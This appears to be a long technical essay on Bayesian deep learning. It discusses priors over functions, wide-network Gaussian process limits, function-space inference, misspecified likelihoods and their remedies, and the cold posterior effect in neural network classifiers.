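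$$\frac{p(f^*\mid D)}{p(f_{\text{bad}}\mid D)} = \frac{1\times p(f^*)}{1\times p(f_{\text{bad}})}$$

4. If the prior gives the two functions similar probability, so does the posterior. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior "generalization-agnostic".

Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. A new example may rule out this $f_{\text{bad}}$, but another function will fit the enlarged training set and give wrong answers on other inputs. Suppose ten functions agree on all the training data but each labels a new photograph differently. With equal priors, each has a posterior probability of 10%, whether $D$ holds a hundred examples or a hundred million. If the prior makes the correct function 1,000 times as probable as each of the others, that function's posterior probability is 99.1%, whatever the size of $D$.

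I think that in Bayesian inference generally, data can only rule out functions that don't fit them, and the prior ranks the rest.

However, this conclusion requires the prior to be indifferent among all the functions, which is a strong condition. Giving $f^*$ and one bad function equal prior probability is not enough, because the uncertainty about a new image depends on the total prior probability of all the functions that give it each label.

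Gelada and Buckman think real priors may well be like that, but they label this part of the post "pure speculation". They observe that a Gaussian prior gives similar density to nearby weight settings, and that training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting point, whether the labels are correct or corrupted. Good and bad weights should therefore have similar prior density. Gelada and Buckman suggest that Bayesian networks nevertheless predict reasonably well because the approximations in use may land far from the true posterior, which would itself be useless.

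The first step is wrong because prior probability depends on volume in weight space as well as density. If the settings for $f^*$ fill a region twice as wide as those for $f_{\text{bad}}$ in each of 100 directions, then at equal density $f^*$ has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the prior probability. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online essay, describes theoretical and experimental work by Mingard suggesting that simple functions occupy most of a network's weight space. The essay calls the results suggestive but not decisive, and a bias towards simple functions helps only where the true function is simple.

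### The reply from architecture

Wilson agrees that a vague prior directly over functions would be disastrous. It would amount to white noise, in which the value at one input gives no information about the value at another. But a vague prior over the weights of a convolutional network is different, because every network drawn from it applies each of its small filters across the whole image. This architecture rules out most of the functions that a vague prior over functions would allow.

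*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes a comparison on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier gets 54% of test images right when it works on raw pixels, and 71% when the images first pass through a convolutional network with random, untrained weights. The random network has seen no labels, so the gain comes from its architecture.

They also drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and measured how strongly its score for one class correlates between pairs of MNIST digits. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation was 0.88 to 0.90 for two images of the same digit and 0.75 to 0.85 for different digits. So even before training, the network's scores for two zeros tend to be more alike than its scores for a zero and a one. The gap is small, and part of it is unsurprising because two zeros share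 many pixels.

"Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization" answers the corrupted-label argument using Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, a Gaussian process fitted the training set perfectly and scored 10.4% on test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels it scored 54.3%. A model that can fit random labels can therefore still generalise, provided its prior gives them little probability. The evidence $p(D)$ is the probability the prior gives to the data, and its estimated value fell steadily as more labels were corrupted, both for a Gaussian process and for a 20-layer residual network. The estimate for the network is rough because it relies on a Gaussian approximation around a single peak of the posterior.

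A more direct test is available, because the Bayesian prediction for a new label is itself a ratio of two evidences:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D) = \frac{p(D, y^*)}{p(D)}$$

If a prior treated every labeling of the images as equally likely, adding a correct label would lower the evidence as much as adding a wrong one, and a ten-class classifier would average 10% accuracy on new images. Averaging predictions over HMC samples gave 89.6%. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that this average also had the best log predictive density of the methods compared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. HMC was the most careful approximation, so its results on these ordinary test images count against the suggestion that Bayesian networks work only because their approximations are bad.

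Gelada and Buckman's more modest point still holds. They say that anyone who claims good uncertainty estimates is also claiming a good prior and should provide evidence for it. The worry is not purely theoretical, since Fisher and Marzouk's networks fitted the data equally well but kept making different predictions as network and dataset grew together.

### What random networks predict

To examine the prior over functions directly, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) drew weights for a ResNet-20 from a Gaussian with variance 1, ran the CIFAR-10 training images through each random network, and averaged its class probabilities over all the images. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes regardless of the image. The favored classes varied from draw to draw, so the average over 100 networks was nearly even across classes. Under this prior, it is nearly certain that almost all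 photographs show the same one or two things. They judged it a poor prior and found similar results when they scaled the variances layer by layer.

Wilson and Izmailov's correlations suggest why a network can put nearly every image in the same class, though they come from a different network and dataset. If a network's score for "cat" has a correlation of 0.8 between any two images, about 80% of its variance is common to all images, and the class with the highest shared score ranks first for nearly all of them. Large weights then make the probabilities more extreme. For two classes, scores of 0.5 and 0 give probabilities of 62% and 38%, while scores of 5 and 0 give 99.3% and 0.7%. A smaller prior variance for the weights evens out the probabilities but doesn't change which class ranks first.

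A few labelled images are enough to rule out a network that puts every image in the same class, so a prior that favours such networks may do little harm after training. The HMC experiments support this. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* varied the prior variance on CIFAR-10 and on IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Very small variances hurt performance, but a wide range of larger ones worked well, and every setting beat ordinary training. The IMDB experiments also included two other families of prior.

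| Prior on each weight | Accuracy | Log predictive density | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | −0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | −0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 0.869 | −0.304 | 0.024 |

Each row comes from 80 samples of a single chain, so differences this small may be noise. The researchers explain the insensitivity to scale by noting that a large variance makes each sampled classifier extremely confident, and beyond some point more variance changes nothing. Their average can still be well calibrated. On some test images the chain switched between giving the true label a probability near 1 and near 0.

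In the HMC comparison, architecture mattered much more than the prior on the weights. That supports Wilson's side, but the comparison covered only priors that treat weights as independent and centre them on zero. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* measured the weights of networks after ordinary training and found strong spatial correlations in convolutional networks and heavy tails in fully connected ones. Priors with these features improved performance on several image datasets. The HMC comparison also used test data much like the training data, and the example of the always-black pixels shows how much the prior can matter when the two differ.

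### Networks with more weights than they need

In a March 2026 defence of the Gaussian prior, Kobialka and colleagues studied networks with more hidden units than the task requires. They found that as this redundancy increases, the posterior distribution of each individual weight becomes more like its prior.

The simplest case is a linear network with $M$ hidden units, $f(x) = \sum_m w_{1,m}w_{2,m}\,x$, and data that fix the slope at $\beta$. As $M$ grows, the variance of each weight approaches the prior variance, and the covariance between the two weights of a unit is $\beta/M$. With $\beta = 1$ and 100 units, each pair has a covariance of only 0.01, so its distribution looks almost the same as the prior. But the products of the 100 pairs still sum to a slope of exactly 1. In samples from larger nonlinear networks, many individual weights were also distributed like the prior, with an intricate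 pattern of correlations among them. There was no sign that sampling ignores the data in wide networks, as mean-field inference can.

When a network has many more weights than training examples, the posterior is roughly the same as the prior in most directions in weight space. Near a peak of the posterior, the data constrain only the directions that change some training output. A network with 10,000 weights, one output and 1,000 training examples has at most 1,000 such directions. In the other 9,000 or more, the Gaussian approximation to the posterior has exactly the prior variance.

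Kobialka and colleagues take this "prior conformity" as a reason to think that a Gaussian prior on weights is meaningful, since the prior describes how the weights end up. This doesn't show that the prior over functions is good. Like the weights on always-black pixels, the 9,000 free directions may still affect predictions for new inputs.

### The limit of infinite width

For very wide networks, mathematicians can write the prior over functions down. Neal showed in the 1990s that it becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

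$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\phi(u_m\cdot x)$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function, the incoming weights $u_m$ are standard Gaussian and the outgoing weights $v_m$ have variance $1/M$. Without that shrinking variance, the outputs would grow without limit as one added units. The output is a sum of $M$ independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as $M$ grows, with covariance

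$$k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\phi(u\cdot x)\,\phi(u\cdot x')\big]$$

This covariance function, or kernel, determines how similar the outputs for two inputs tend to be. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the exact posterior converges as well as the prior. For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average prediction then has a formula that needs no sampling:

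$$k_*^\top\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

Here $y$ is the vector of training labels, $K$ is the matrix of covariances between all pairs of training inputs, and $k_*$ is the vector of covariances between the new input and each training input.

The difficulty is the size of $K$. With 50,000 training examples it has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes, and with a million examples it takes up 8 terabytes. Solving the equations exactly takes time proportional to $n^3$, so twice the data means eight times the work, while an epoch of ordinary training takes only twice as long. *Extracting Barrier Distributions from Fusion Cross Sections* (2026), a physics paper, mentions this contrast in describing AutoBNN, which instead builds finite networks whose random draws behave like those of familiar Gaussian processes. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (Antunes de Araújo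 and Gonçalves, 2026) uses the Nyström method, which approximates $K$ through a smaller set of $r$ anchor points and reduces the work to roughly $nr^2$. For a million examples and 1,000 anchors, that is a millionth of $n^3$. Using fewer anchors reduces the work further but makes the approximation less accurate.

Wide networks are also easier to sample after a change of coordinates. *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (Hron, Novak and colleagues, 2022) gives a data-dependent transformation of the weights that makes the posterior approach the prior as the layers widen. The paper's sampler explores faster in wider networks.

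But the limit removes much of the reason for using a neural network. The kernel is fixed before any data arrive, while an ordinary network learns its own features. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) complains that the usual priors, chosen for convenience, turn large Bayesian networks into what MacKay called "simple smoothing devices". *Beyond NNGP* (2026) shows how a different way of taking the limit can bring feature learning back. In its analysis, the improbability of a function $h$ under the prior is

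$$\inf_{\kappa}\Big\{\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert_\kappa^2 + I(\kappa)\Big\}$$

where the first term measures how badly $h$ fits the kernel $\kappa$, and $I(\kappa)$ how unusual that kernel is for a random network. The standard limit allows only the kernel for which $I(\kappa)$ is zero. Here an unusual kernel is possible if it suits the function well enough.

### Setting the prior on functions directly

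Variational inference can also work with functions in place of weights. Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, give the ideal objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\big[\log p(D\mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p_0(f)\big)$$

The function-space objective is the weight-space objective with the prior over weights replaced by a chosen prior over functions, $p_0(f)$. Swapping hidden units or rescaling weights without changing the function no longer matters, because the objective compares only functions. One could choose a prior that favors smooth or periodic functions.

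The second term, the divergence from the prior $p_0$, is the obstacle. If $p_0$ comes from a neural network or a simulator, one can sample functions from it but has no formula for their density. If $p_0$ is a Gaussian process, *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) notes that the divergence from a finite network is usually infinite. A network with a fixed number of weights can produce only a small subset of all possible functions, and the Gaussian process gives that subset probability zero. The paper avoids the problem by keeping a prior on the weights and adding a penalty for networks whose outputs at selected inputs stray from what the function prior favours.

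Most methods likewise compare functions only at a finite set of inputs. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (2025) describes one that treats the network as linear in its weights around their mean $\mu$. The outputs then form a Gaussian process with covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x')^\top$, where $J(x)$ holds the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights and $\Sigma$ is the weights' covariance. At a finite set of points, the divergence has a closed form. Computing $J$ directly takes one backward pass per output per point, so 100 points and ten classes need 1,000 passes at every training step, compared with 100 for an ordinary batch of 100 examples. To save computation, the method ignores correlations between points, the same kind of simplification that made mean-field inference over weights unreliable.

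Someone must also choose the inputs at which to compare the functions. A comparison at 100 images does little to constrain the network's behaviour far from all of them, and a prior over functions should help most on unfamiliar inputs.

Ortega and colleagues avoid part of this problem by changing what the method learns. They draw a function from the prior, replace its values at a few chosen inputs with learned ones, and spread the correction to other inputs according to the prior's covariance. The learned part is a short list of numbers, and the divergence of their distribution from a standard Gaussian is easy to compute. This makes the calculation exact for a substitute prior that has the same mean and covariance as the original but may otherwise differ from it. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as existing ones.

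None of this determines which prior over functions to choose. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* points out that people mostly choose Gaussian processes, which brings back the fixed kernel. The method it proposes requires a collection of related datasets, from which it learns a prior that gives functions that worked on earlier tasks higher probability on the next one.

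## What Bayes' rule does when the likelihood is wrong

A better prior over functions does not correct a wrong likelihood, which encodes assumptions about how the data arose. Squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise with the same variance at every input, and cross-entropy corresponds to labels drawn independently with the probabilities the network gives. A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights describes how the data arose, and almost every model in practical use is misspecified to some degree.

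### The closest wrong model

Suppose that 70% of the images from some source show cats and that nothing in an image helps to tell which ones. The model contains only two networks, one that gives every image a 90% chance of being a cat and one that gives every image a 50% chance. Both are wrong, but the 50% network is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_w)$, is the average log-probability lost per image by predicting with the distribution $p_w$ that the weights $w$ imply instead of the true distribution $p_0$. It is 0.154 for the 90% network and 0.082 for the 50% network, and the difference of 0.071 accumulates with every image. If the two networks start out equally probable, the 50% network is typically about 1,260 times as probable as the other after 100 images and about $10^{31}$ times as probable after 1,000.

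The same arithmetic holds in general. If $w^*$ is the closest setting, then for any other setting

$$\log\frac{p(w\mid D)}{p(w^*\mid D)} \approx -n\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_w) - \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_{w^*})\big] + \log\frac{p(w)}{p(w^*)}$$

The prior contributes a fixed amount to the log posterior, while the likelihood term grows with the number of observations $n$. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, credit Berk with showing in 1966 and 1970 that the posterior shrinks to the point in the model closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters, provided the model is not too large and the prior puts enough probability near the closest point.

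In the cat example, the epistemic uncertainty falls to zero because only one network is left. The prediction for each image has an entropy of 1 bit, all counted as aleatoric, although the real noise is 0.88 bits. The predicted probability stays at 50%, which is 20 points too low, no matter how many images are added.

### A wrong noise level

Kleijn and van der Vaart also worked out how wide the posterior is around the closest point. Suppose someone estimates a mean from 100 observations with a prior vague enough to ignore, and assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 when it is really 1. The posterior's standard deviation is $0.1/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$, but the estimate's real error is typically $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. A nominal 95% interval extends 0.0196 either side of the estimate and covers the true mean only about 16% of the time.

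If the error runs the other way, with assumed noise of 1 and real noise of 0.1, the posterior is ten times too wide. A posterior temperature $T$ can correct the width in both cases. It divides the log-posterior by a number:

$$p_T(w\mid D) \propto \big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

Setting the temperature $T$ to 1 gives Bayes' rule. A "cold" posterior, with $T$ below 1, is sharper, and a "warm" one, with $T$ above 1, is more spread out. If the posterior is Gaussian, tempering multiplies its variance by $T$.

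| | Assumed noise 0.1, real noise 1 | Assumed noise 1, real noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior standard deviation of the mean | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Typical error of the estimate | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | 16% | nearly 100% |
| Temperature that corrects the width | 100 | 0.01 |
| Predicted spread of a new observation at $T=1$ | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Predicted spread at the corrected temperature | 0.14 | 1.00 |
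| Real spread of new observations | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Misspecification can therefore call for a warmer or a colder posterior. As the last three rows show, the temperature that gives the right uncertainty about the mean hardly changes the predictions, because most of the predicted spread comes from the assumed noise. When the assumed noise is too small, matching the real spread would take a temperature of about 10,000, which would roughly double each time the amount of data doubled. When the assumed noise is too large, no temperature can do this, because the predicted spread can't fall below 1.

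Bochkina (2022), in the review *Bernstein – von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, sets out the general form of this mismatch. Let $H$ measure how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at the closest setting, and let $J$ measure how much its gradient varies from one observation to the next. For large $n$,

$$\text{posterior covariance} \approx \frac{H^{-1}}{n}, \qquad \text{covariance of the estimate} \approx \frac{H^{-1}JH^{-1}}{n}$$

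The expression on the right is the "sandwich" covariance. If the likelihood is correct, $J$ equals $H$ and the two covariances agree. In the example with too little assumed noise, $H$ is 100 and $J$ is 10,000, which gives a posterior variance of 0.0001 and a sandwich variance of 0.01. With many weights, the sandwich can be wider than the posterior in some directions and narrower in others. A single temperature rescales every direction by the same factor, so it can't correct them all.

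A temperature other than 1 can also improve predictions when the likelihood is correct. Odgers and colleagues showed this for mean-field approximations, where changing the temperature partly offsets the approximation's errors.

### When easy data mislead the posterior

The result that the posterior concentrates on the closest model applies to very large samples. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple regression problem in which the posterior moves away from that model over a long range of sample sizes before concentrating on it.

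A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, every input and the output were zero. On tails, the inputs came from standard Gaussians, and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/20. The candidate models were linear regressions on the first k inputs, for k from 0 to 50, with a prior that favoured smaller models. The models were wrong only in assuming the same noise variance at every point. The closest model in the set has four inputs, the correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of zero and 1/20. In a control experiment, every point was generated as on tails but with noise variance 1/40, so the constant-variance assumption was correct.

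In the control, Bayesian averaging over the models did very well. With the coin-toss data, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs. It overfitted, had a high squared error, and understated that error. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and recovery took more data when the models had up to 100 inputs than when they had up to 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with an unlimited list of models, though their experiments don't prove this.

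The zero points do harm even though they lie exactly on the correct regression line. In a large model with a small noise variance, the lines that fit the data all pass close to zero at the zero points and fan out elsewhere. Averaging these lines over the posterior has the same effect as adding noise away from zero but not at zero, which matches the pattern in the data. No single model with constant noise can reproduce this pattern. The complex models therefore have a high likelihood as a group, although each one predicts the output badly.

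The average has a better log predictive density than the closest single model, and Grünwald and van Ommen say standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about that score. Standard Bayes fails for someone who wants a good regression line or a reliable estimate of its squared error. They call their design "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data produce the same effect.

### The average loss and the loss of the average

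Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, argues that when the likelihood is wrong, the posterior predicts badly because it concentrates on one model.

The argument starts from the objective of variational inference. If one lets $q$ be any distribution at all, and not only a simple one, the best choice is the exact posterior. Divided by $n$ and with the sign reversed, the objective that the posterior minimises is

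$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\Big[-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\Big] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}{n}$$

The penalty on the right fades as data accumulate. What remains is the average loss of single networks drawn from $q$, and the way to minimise an average is to put all the probability on the network with the lowest loss. But the Bayesian prediction is an average of the networks' probabilities, and its loss is a different quantity. Because minus the logarithm is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

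$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[-\log \mathbb{E}_{q}\,p(y\mid x,w)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,w)\big]$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average loss. The two networks from the cat example show how much these losses can differ.

| Probability given to the networks | Average loss | Loss of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
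| All on the 50% network | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| All on the 90% network | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| Half on each | 0.729 | 0.611 |

With half the weight on each network, the averaged prediction is exactly 70%, which gives a loss of 0.611, the lowest any prediction can achieve here. But the posterior eventually puts all its weight on the 50% network, which has the lowest average loss of any single network. Masegosa proves that minimising the models' average loss also gives the best averaged prediction only if no average of models beats the best single model. This condition holds when the model is correct but may fail when it is misspecified.

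Masegosa's remedy is a tighter version of Jensen's inequality, which subtracts a term that grows with the variance of the networks' predictions and so favours mixtures of different networks. In the cat example, minimising the tighter bound with plentiful data puts about 28% of the probability on the 90% network. The averaged prediction is then 61%, with a loss of 0.627, which is much lower than the posterior's loss but still above the best mixture's because the inequality remains loose. Masegosa also shows the method on a linear regression whose assumed noise is too small. It spreads out the distribution over the intercept until the predictions are as scattered as the data, as the temperature of 10,000 would do in the noise example.

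The cat example exaggerates the problem because its networks are so rigid. A real classifier could output 70% by itself, and averaging would then not help with unlimited data. Masegosa's objection applies mainly where no setting of the weights can express the right distribution, such as when the noise level is fixed.

Grünwald and van Ommen want the posterior to concentrate on the closest model, while Masegosa wants to prevent this. They disagree because they measure performance differently, and a spread-out posterior can improve the log predictive density while making the regression line less accurate.

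### Raising the likelihood to a power

The best-known remedy is the power posterior, which raises the likelihood to an exponent $\eta$, also called the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)^{\eta}\,p(w)$$

An exponent $\eta$ below 1 on the likelihood gives the data less weight, so 100 observations with $\eta=0.4$ count as much as 40. A temperature also rescales the prior. With a Gaussian prior of variance $v$, temperature $T$ gives the same posterior as an exponent of $1/T$ and a prior variance of $Tv$.

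The exponent is hard to choose. The usual Bayesian method scores each candidate by the probability that its averaged prediction gives to each observation in turn. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this tends to select values near 1, because the averaged prediction benefits from the fan of bad lines. Their SafeBayes algorithm instead averages the losses of individual models. For each candidate $\eta$ and each observation $i$, it computes the power posterior from the observations before $i$, draws single models from that posterior, and averages their losses on observation $i$. It then selects the $\eta$ with the smallest total loss over all observations.

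SafeBayes worked well on the coin-toss data. In one version with 100 points, it selected a likelihood exponent of about 0.4. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control to reach the same squared error, as expected when half of the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

The SafeBayes experiments used 25 exponents, so applying the algorithm as written to a neural network with 50,000 training images would mean computing 1.25 million posteriors. Other methods choose the exponent to give the posterior's intervals the right coverage, or to match the expected gain in information. In the example where the assumed noise is too low, matching the coverage gives $\eta=0.01$.

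With enough data, the choice of exponent makes little difference to predictions, at least in ordinary statistical models. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that, as the sample grows, the predictions from all exponents in any fixed positive range become indistinguishable from those of the point estimate. This happens because the posteriors all shrink to the same point. For example, with a known noise variance of 1, a vague prior, $n$ observations and exponent $\eta$, the predicted variance of a new observation is $1 + 1/(n\eta)$. With 100 observations, it is 1.1 for $\eta=0.1$ and 1.01 for $\eta=1$. With 10,000 observations, it is 1.001 and 1.0001.

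The exponent does matter in small samples. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, three tosses all come up tails with probability 6.4%. The point estimate then assigns heads zero probability, so the loss is infinite the first time heads comes up. Any moderate exponent avoids this because the prior still has some influence. In the paper's simulations of a similar problem, the exponent still affected predictions in some datasets of 100 observations.

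The theorem also holds for misspecified models. If the closest model is miscalibrated, every power posterior that concentrates on it is miscalibrated too, so changing the exponent can't fix the problem. Wu and Martin propose also applying the exponent to the likelihood when making predictions. In the noise example where the model assumes too little noise, an exponent of 0.01 then gives the correct predicted variance of about 1.01.

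McLatchie, Fong and colleagues warn that neural networks never meet the assumptions of their theorem. The posterior of a large network doesn't shrink to a single setting of the weights, so the exponent may affect its predictions as it would in a small sample, however much data there is.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Generalised Bayes gives up the claim that the likelihood describes the data at all. It replaces minus the log-likelihood with any loss $\ell$ that measures what the user cares about:

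$$p(w\mid D)\propto \exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w; x_i,y_i)\Big)\,p(w)$$

According to Bochkina, Bissiri and colleagues justified this rule by showing that the resulting distribution minimises the expected loss plus the divergence from the prior. Knoblauch and colleagues developed this optimisation view further. A user worried about outliers can choose a loss that limits the influence of any one observation, without having to assume a distribution for the noise.

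When a loss replaces the negative log-likelihood, its scale is arbitrary. Squared error is 10,000 times as large in centimetres as in metres, so the same measurements would give posteriors whose widths differ by a factor of 100 unless a multiplier on the loss compensates. A loss also needn't correspond to any probability distribution over outcomes, and if it doesn't, the posterior over weights gives no predictive distribution without a further assumption. Because the rule still averages the loss over individual weight settings, the posterior usually concentrates on one setting, as the ordinary posterior does.

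### Posteriors that aim at the prediction

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, act directly on Masegosa's point. They score the averaged prediction in place of the single settings. With the logarithmic score, their posterior minimises

$$-\frac{\lambda_n}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

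where $\lambda_n$ sets how much the data count. The only structural change from Bayes' rule is that the average now sits inside the logarithm.

If the model is correct, this predictively oriented posterior concentrates on the right setting, as the ordinary one does. If some average of settings predicts better than any single one, it converges to the best average and stays spread out no matter how much data there is. In the cat example, its weight on each network approaches half. In the noise example, it spreads out the mean until the predictions match the data if the assumed noise is too small, but averaging doesn't help if the assumed noise is too large, because it can only add spread. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues proved that for large enough samples their method predicts strictly better than the ordinary posterior whenever averaging helps, and nearly as well when the model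 is correct. Its predictions become calibrated if some average reproduces the true distribution, but generally not otherwise.

Scientists arguably don't become more certain of a wrong model's parameters as they collect more data. For example, measurements of the universe's expansion contradict the standard cosmological model, and collecting more of the same measurements doesn't make cosmologists surer of that model's best-fitting parameters.

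The new posterior loses two conveniences of Bayes' rule. A new observation means solving the whole problem again, because there is no simple way to update the old answer. There is also no explicit formula for the density, and samplers such as HMC need one. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, got round the missing formula by sampling $m$ copies of the weights together, with density

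$$q(w_1,\dots,w_m\mid D)\propto \prod_{i=1}^n\Big\{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(y_i\mid x_i,w_j)\Big\}^{\alpha}\ \prod_{j=1}^m p(w_j)$$

where $\alpha = m\lambda_n/n$. Under Bayes' rule one setting has to account for every observation. Here it is enough if some of the copies account for each one. The approximation improves as $m$ grows, and standard samplers work on it.

One test of the method used measurements of neutrons scattering off calcium nuclei, which physicists describe with a deliberately simplified model. The ordinary posterior's 68% interval covered only half of the observations. A generalised posterior with an outlier-resistant loss was also overconfident, because the model misfits the data systematically, not just at a few outliers. The predictively oriented posterior gave wider and more realistic predictions, and its range for one parameter, the softness of the nuclear surface, agreed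 with accepted values.

On crime counts from 85 regions of France in the 1830s, 16 copies of a nine-parameter model were enough to predict left-out regions significantly better than ordinary Bayes. HMC took about four hours to draw 4,000 samples with 256 copies, and a specialised sampler took about two minutes. The method would be harder to apply to neural networks. The theory suggests that the number of copies should grow like $\sqrt n$, which is about 224 for 50,000 images. For the ResNet-20 of the HMC experiment, that would mean sampling some 60 million weights at once. The theory also doesn't yet cover models that predict an output from an input, such as classifiers.

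### The reply that the model is at fault

Many Bayesians conclude from these failures that we should fix the model and leave Bayes' rule alone. Every toy example here supports them. In the noise example, raising the likelihood to the power $\eta$ has the same effect as multiplying the assumed noise variance by $1/\eta$, so the exponent only corrects the wrong variance indirectly. It is simpler to treat the noise level as unknown and give it a prior, since 100 observations determine it to within about 7%. Fixing Grünwald and van Ommen's regression would require a noise variance that depends on the inputs, and fixing the cat example would require a network that can output 70%.

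In *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Yuling Yao recommends using a reasonable informative prior for neural networks rather than tuning a temperature, because a prior is easier to interpret. Yao also concedes that exact Bayesian computation guarantees less than its advocates often suggest. Yao simulated regression data with 100 observations and 20 inputs, fitted a model of the correct form, and drew posterior samples that passed every diagnostic. A variational approximation whose posterior was too narrow still had a better log predictive density on new data. Bayesian predictions are optimal only on average over datasets drawn from the prior, and Yao suggests that the approximation's narrowness acted as a stronger prior. Gelman adds in a postscript that the full posterior is the right answer if the model is correct, but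 that "the model isn't ever correct".

Finding a better likelihood can also be hard. *Priors Matter* (Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studies deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action by comparing its estimates at successive moments. Bayesian versions usually assume that the differences between these estimates are Gaussian. Statistical tests on trained agents in 19 environments frequently rejected that assumption, and a logistic distribution did not fit well either. The paper still recommends looking for better priors and likelihoods, and replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one improved performance. But the distribution of the differences depends on the environment and the agent's behaviour, and it changed during training, so no single formula is likely to suit every task.

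For image classifiers, the cross-entropy likelihood has no noise level to correct, and a better likelihood is less obvious. The candidates try to account for how people chose and labelled the training images, and for the flipped and shifted copies that developers add to them.

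## Cold posteriors: the experiments and the competing explanations

In 2020 a team based mostly at Google reported that neural network classifiers predict better when the posterior is sharpened beyond what Bayes' rule prescribes. This cold posterior effect suggested that people who spend computation on an accurate posterior may be approximating the wrong distribution.

The sharpening uses the posterior temperature $T$ from the discussion of wrong likelihoods, with a value below 1:

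$$p_T(w\mid D)\;\propto\;\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

A temperature $T$ below 1 raises the likelihood to the power $1/T$, which is equivalent to counting each training example $1/T$ times. At $T=0.1$, 50,000 images count as 500,000 independent ones.

In the opening example, networks A, B and C had likelihoods of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.01, and their averaged probability of "cat" at $T=1$ was 59%. Lowering $T$ to 0.1 makes A about 18 times as probable as B, since $(0.08/0.06)^{10} \approx 18$, and makes C's weight negligible. The average rises to 86%, close to the 90% that A alone gives.

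In a small-batch sampler, cooling means injecting less noise. The noise's standard deviation is proportional to $\sqrt T$, so at $T=10^{-4}$ it is a hundredth of its value at $T=1$. At $T=0$ the sampler is ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

### What the 2020 experiments found

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a small-batch sampler and a Gaussian prior of variance 1. Each run made 1,500 passes through the training images. After the first 150 passes, the sampler raised and lowered its step size in cycles of 50 passes and saved one network at the end of each cycle, which gave 27 networks to average. For comparison, a single network trained in the ordinary way reached 92.2% accuracy.

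At $T=1$ the average of the sampled networks did worse than that single network in both accuracy and log predictive density. Both measures improved markedly once the temperature fell below about 1/10, and the average still beat the single network at $T=10^{-4}$. The second experiment classified IMDB film reviews with a CNN-LSTM, a network that combines convolutional layers with a recurrent one. The best temperatures there were between roughly 0.01 and 0.2.

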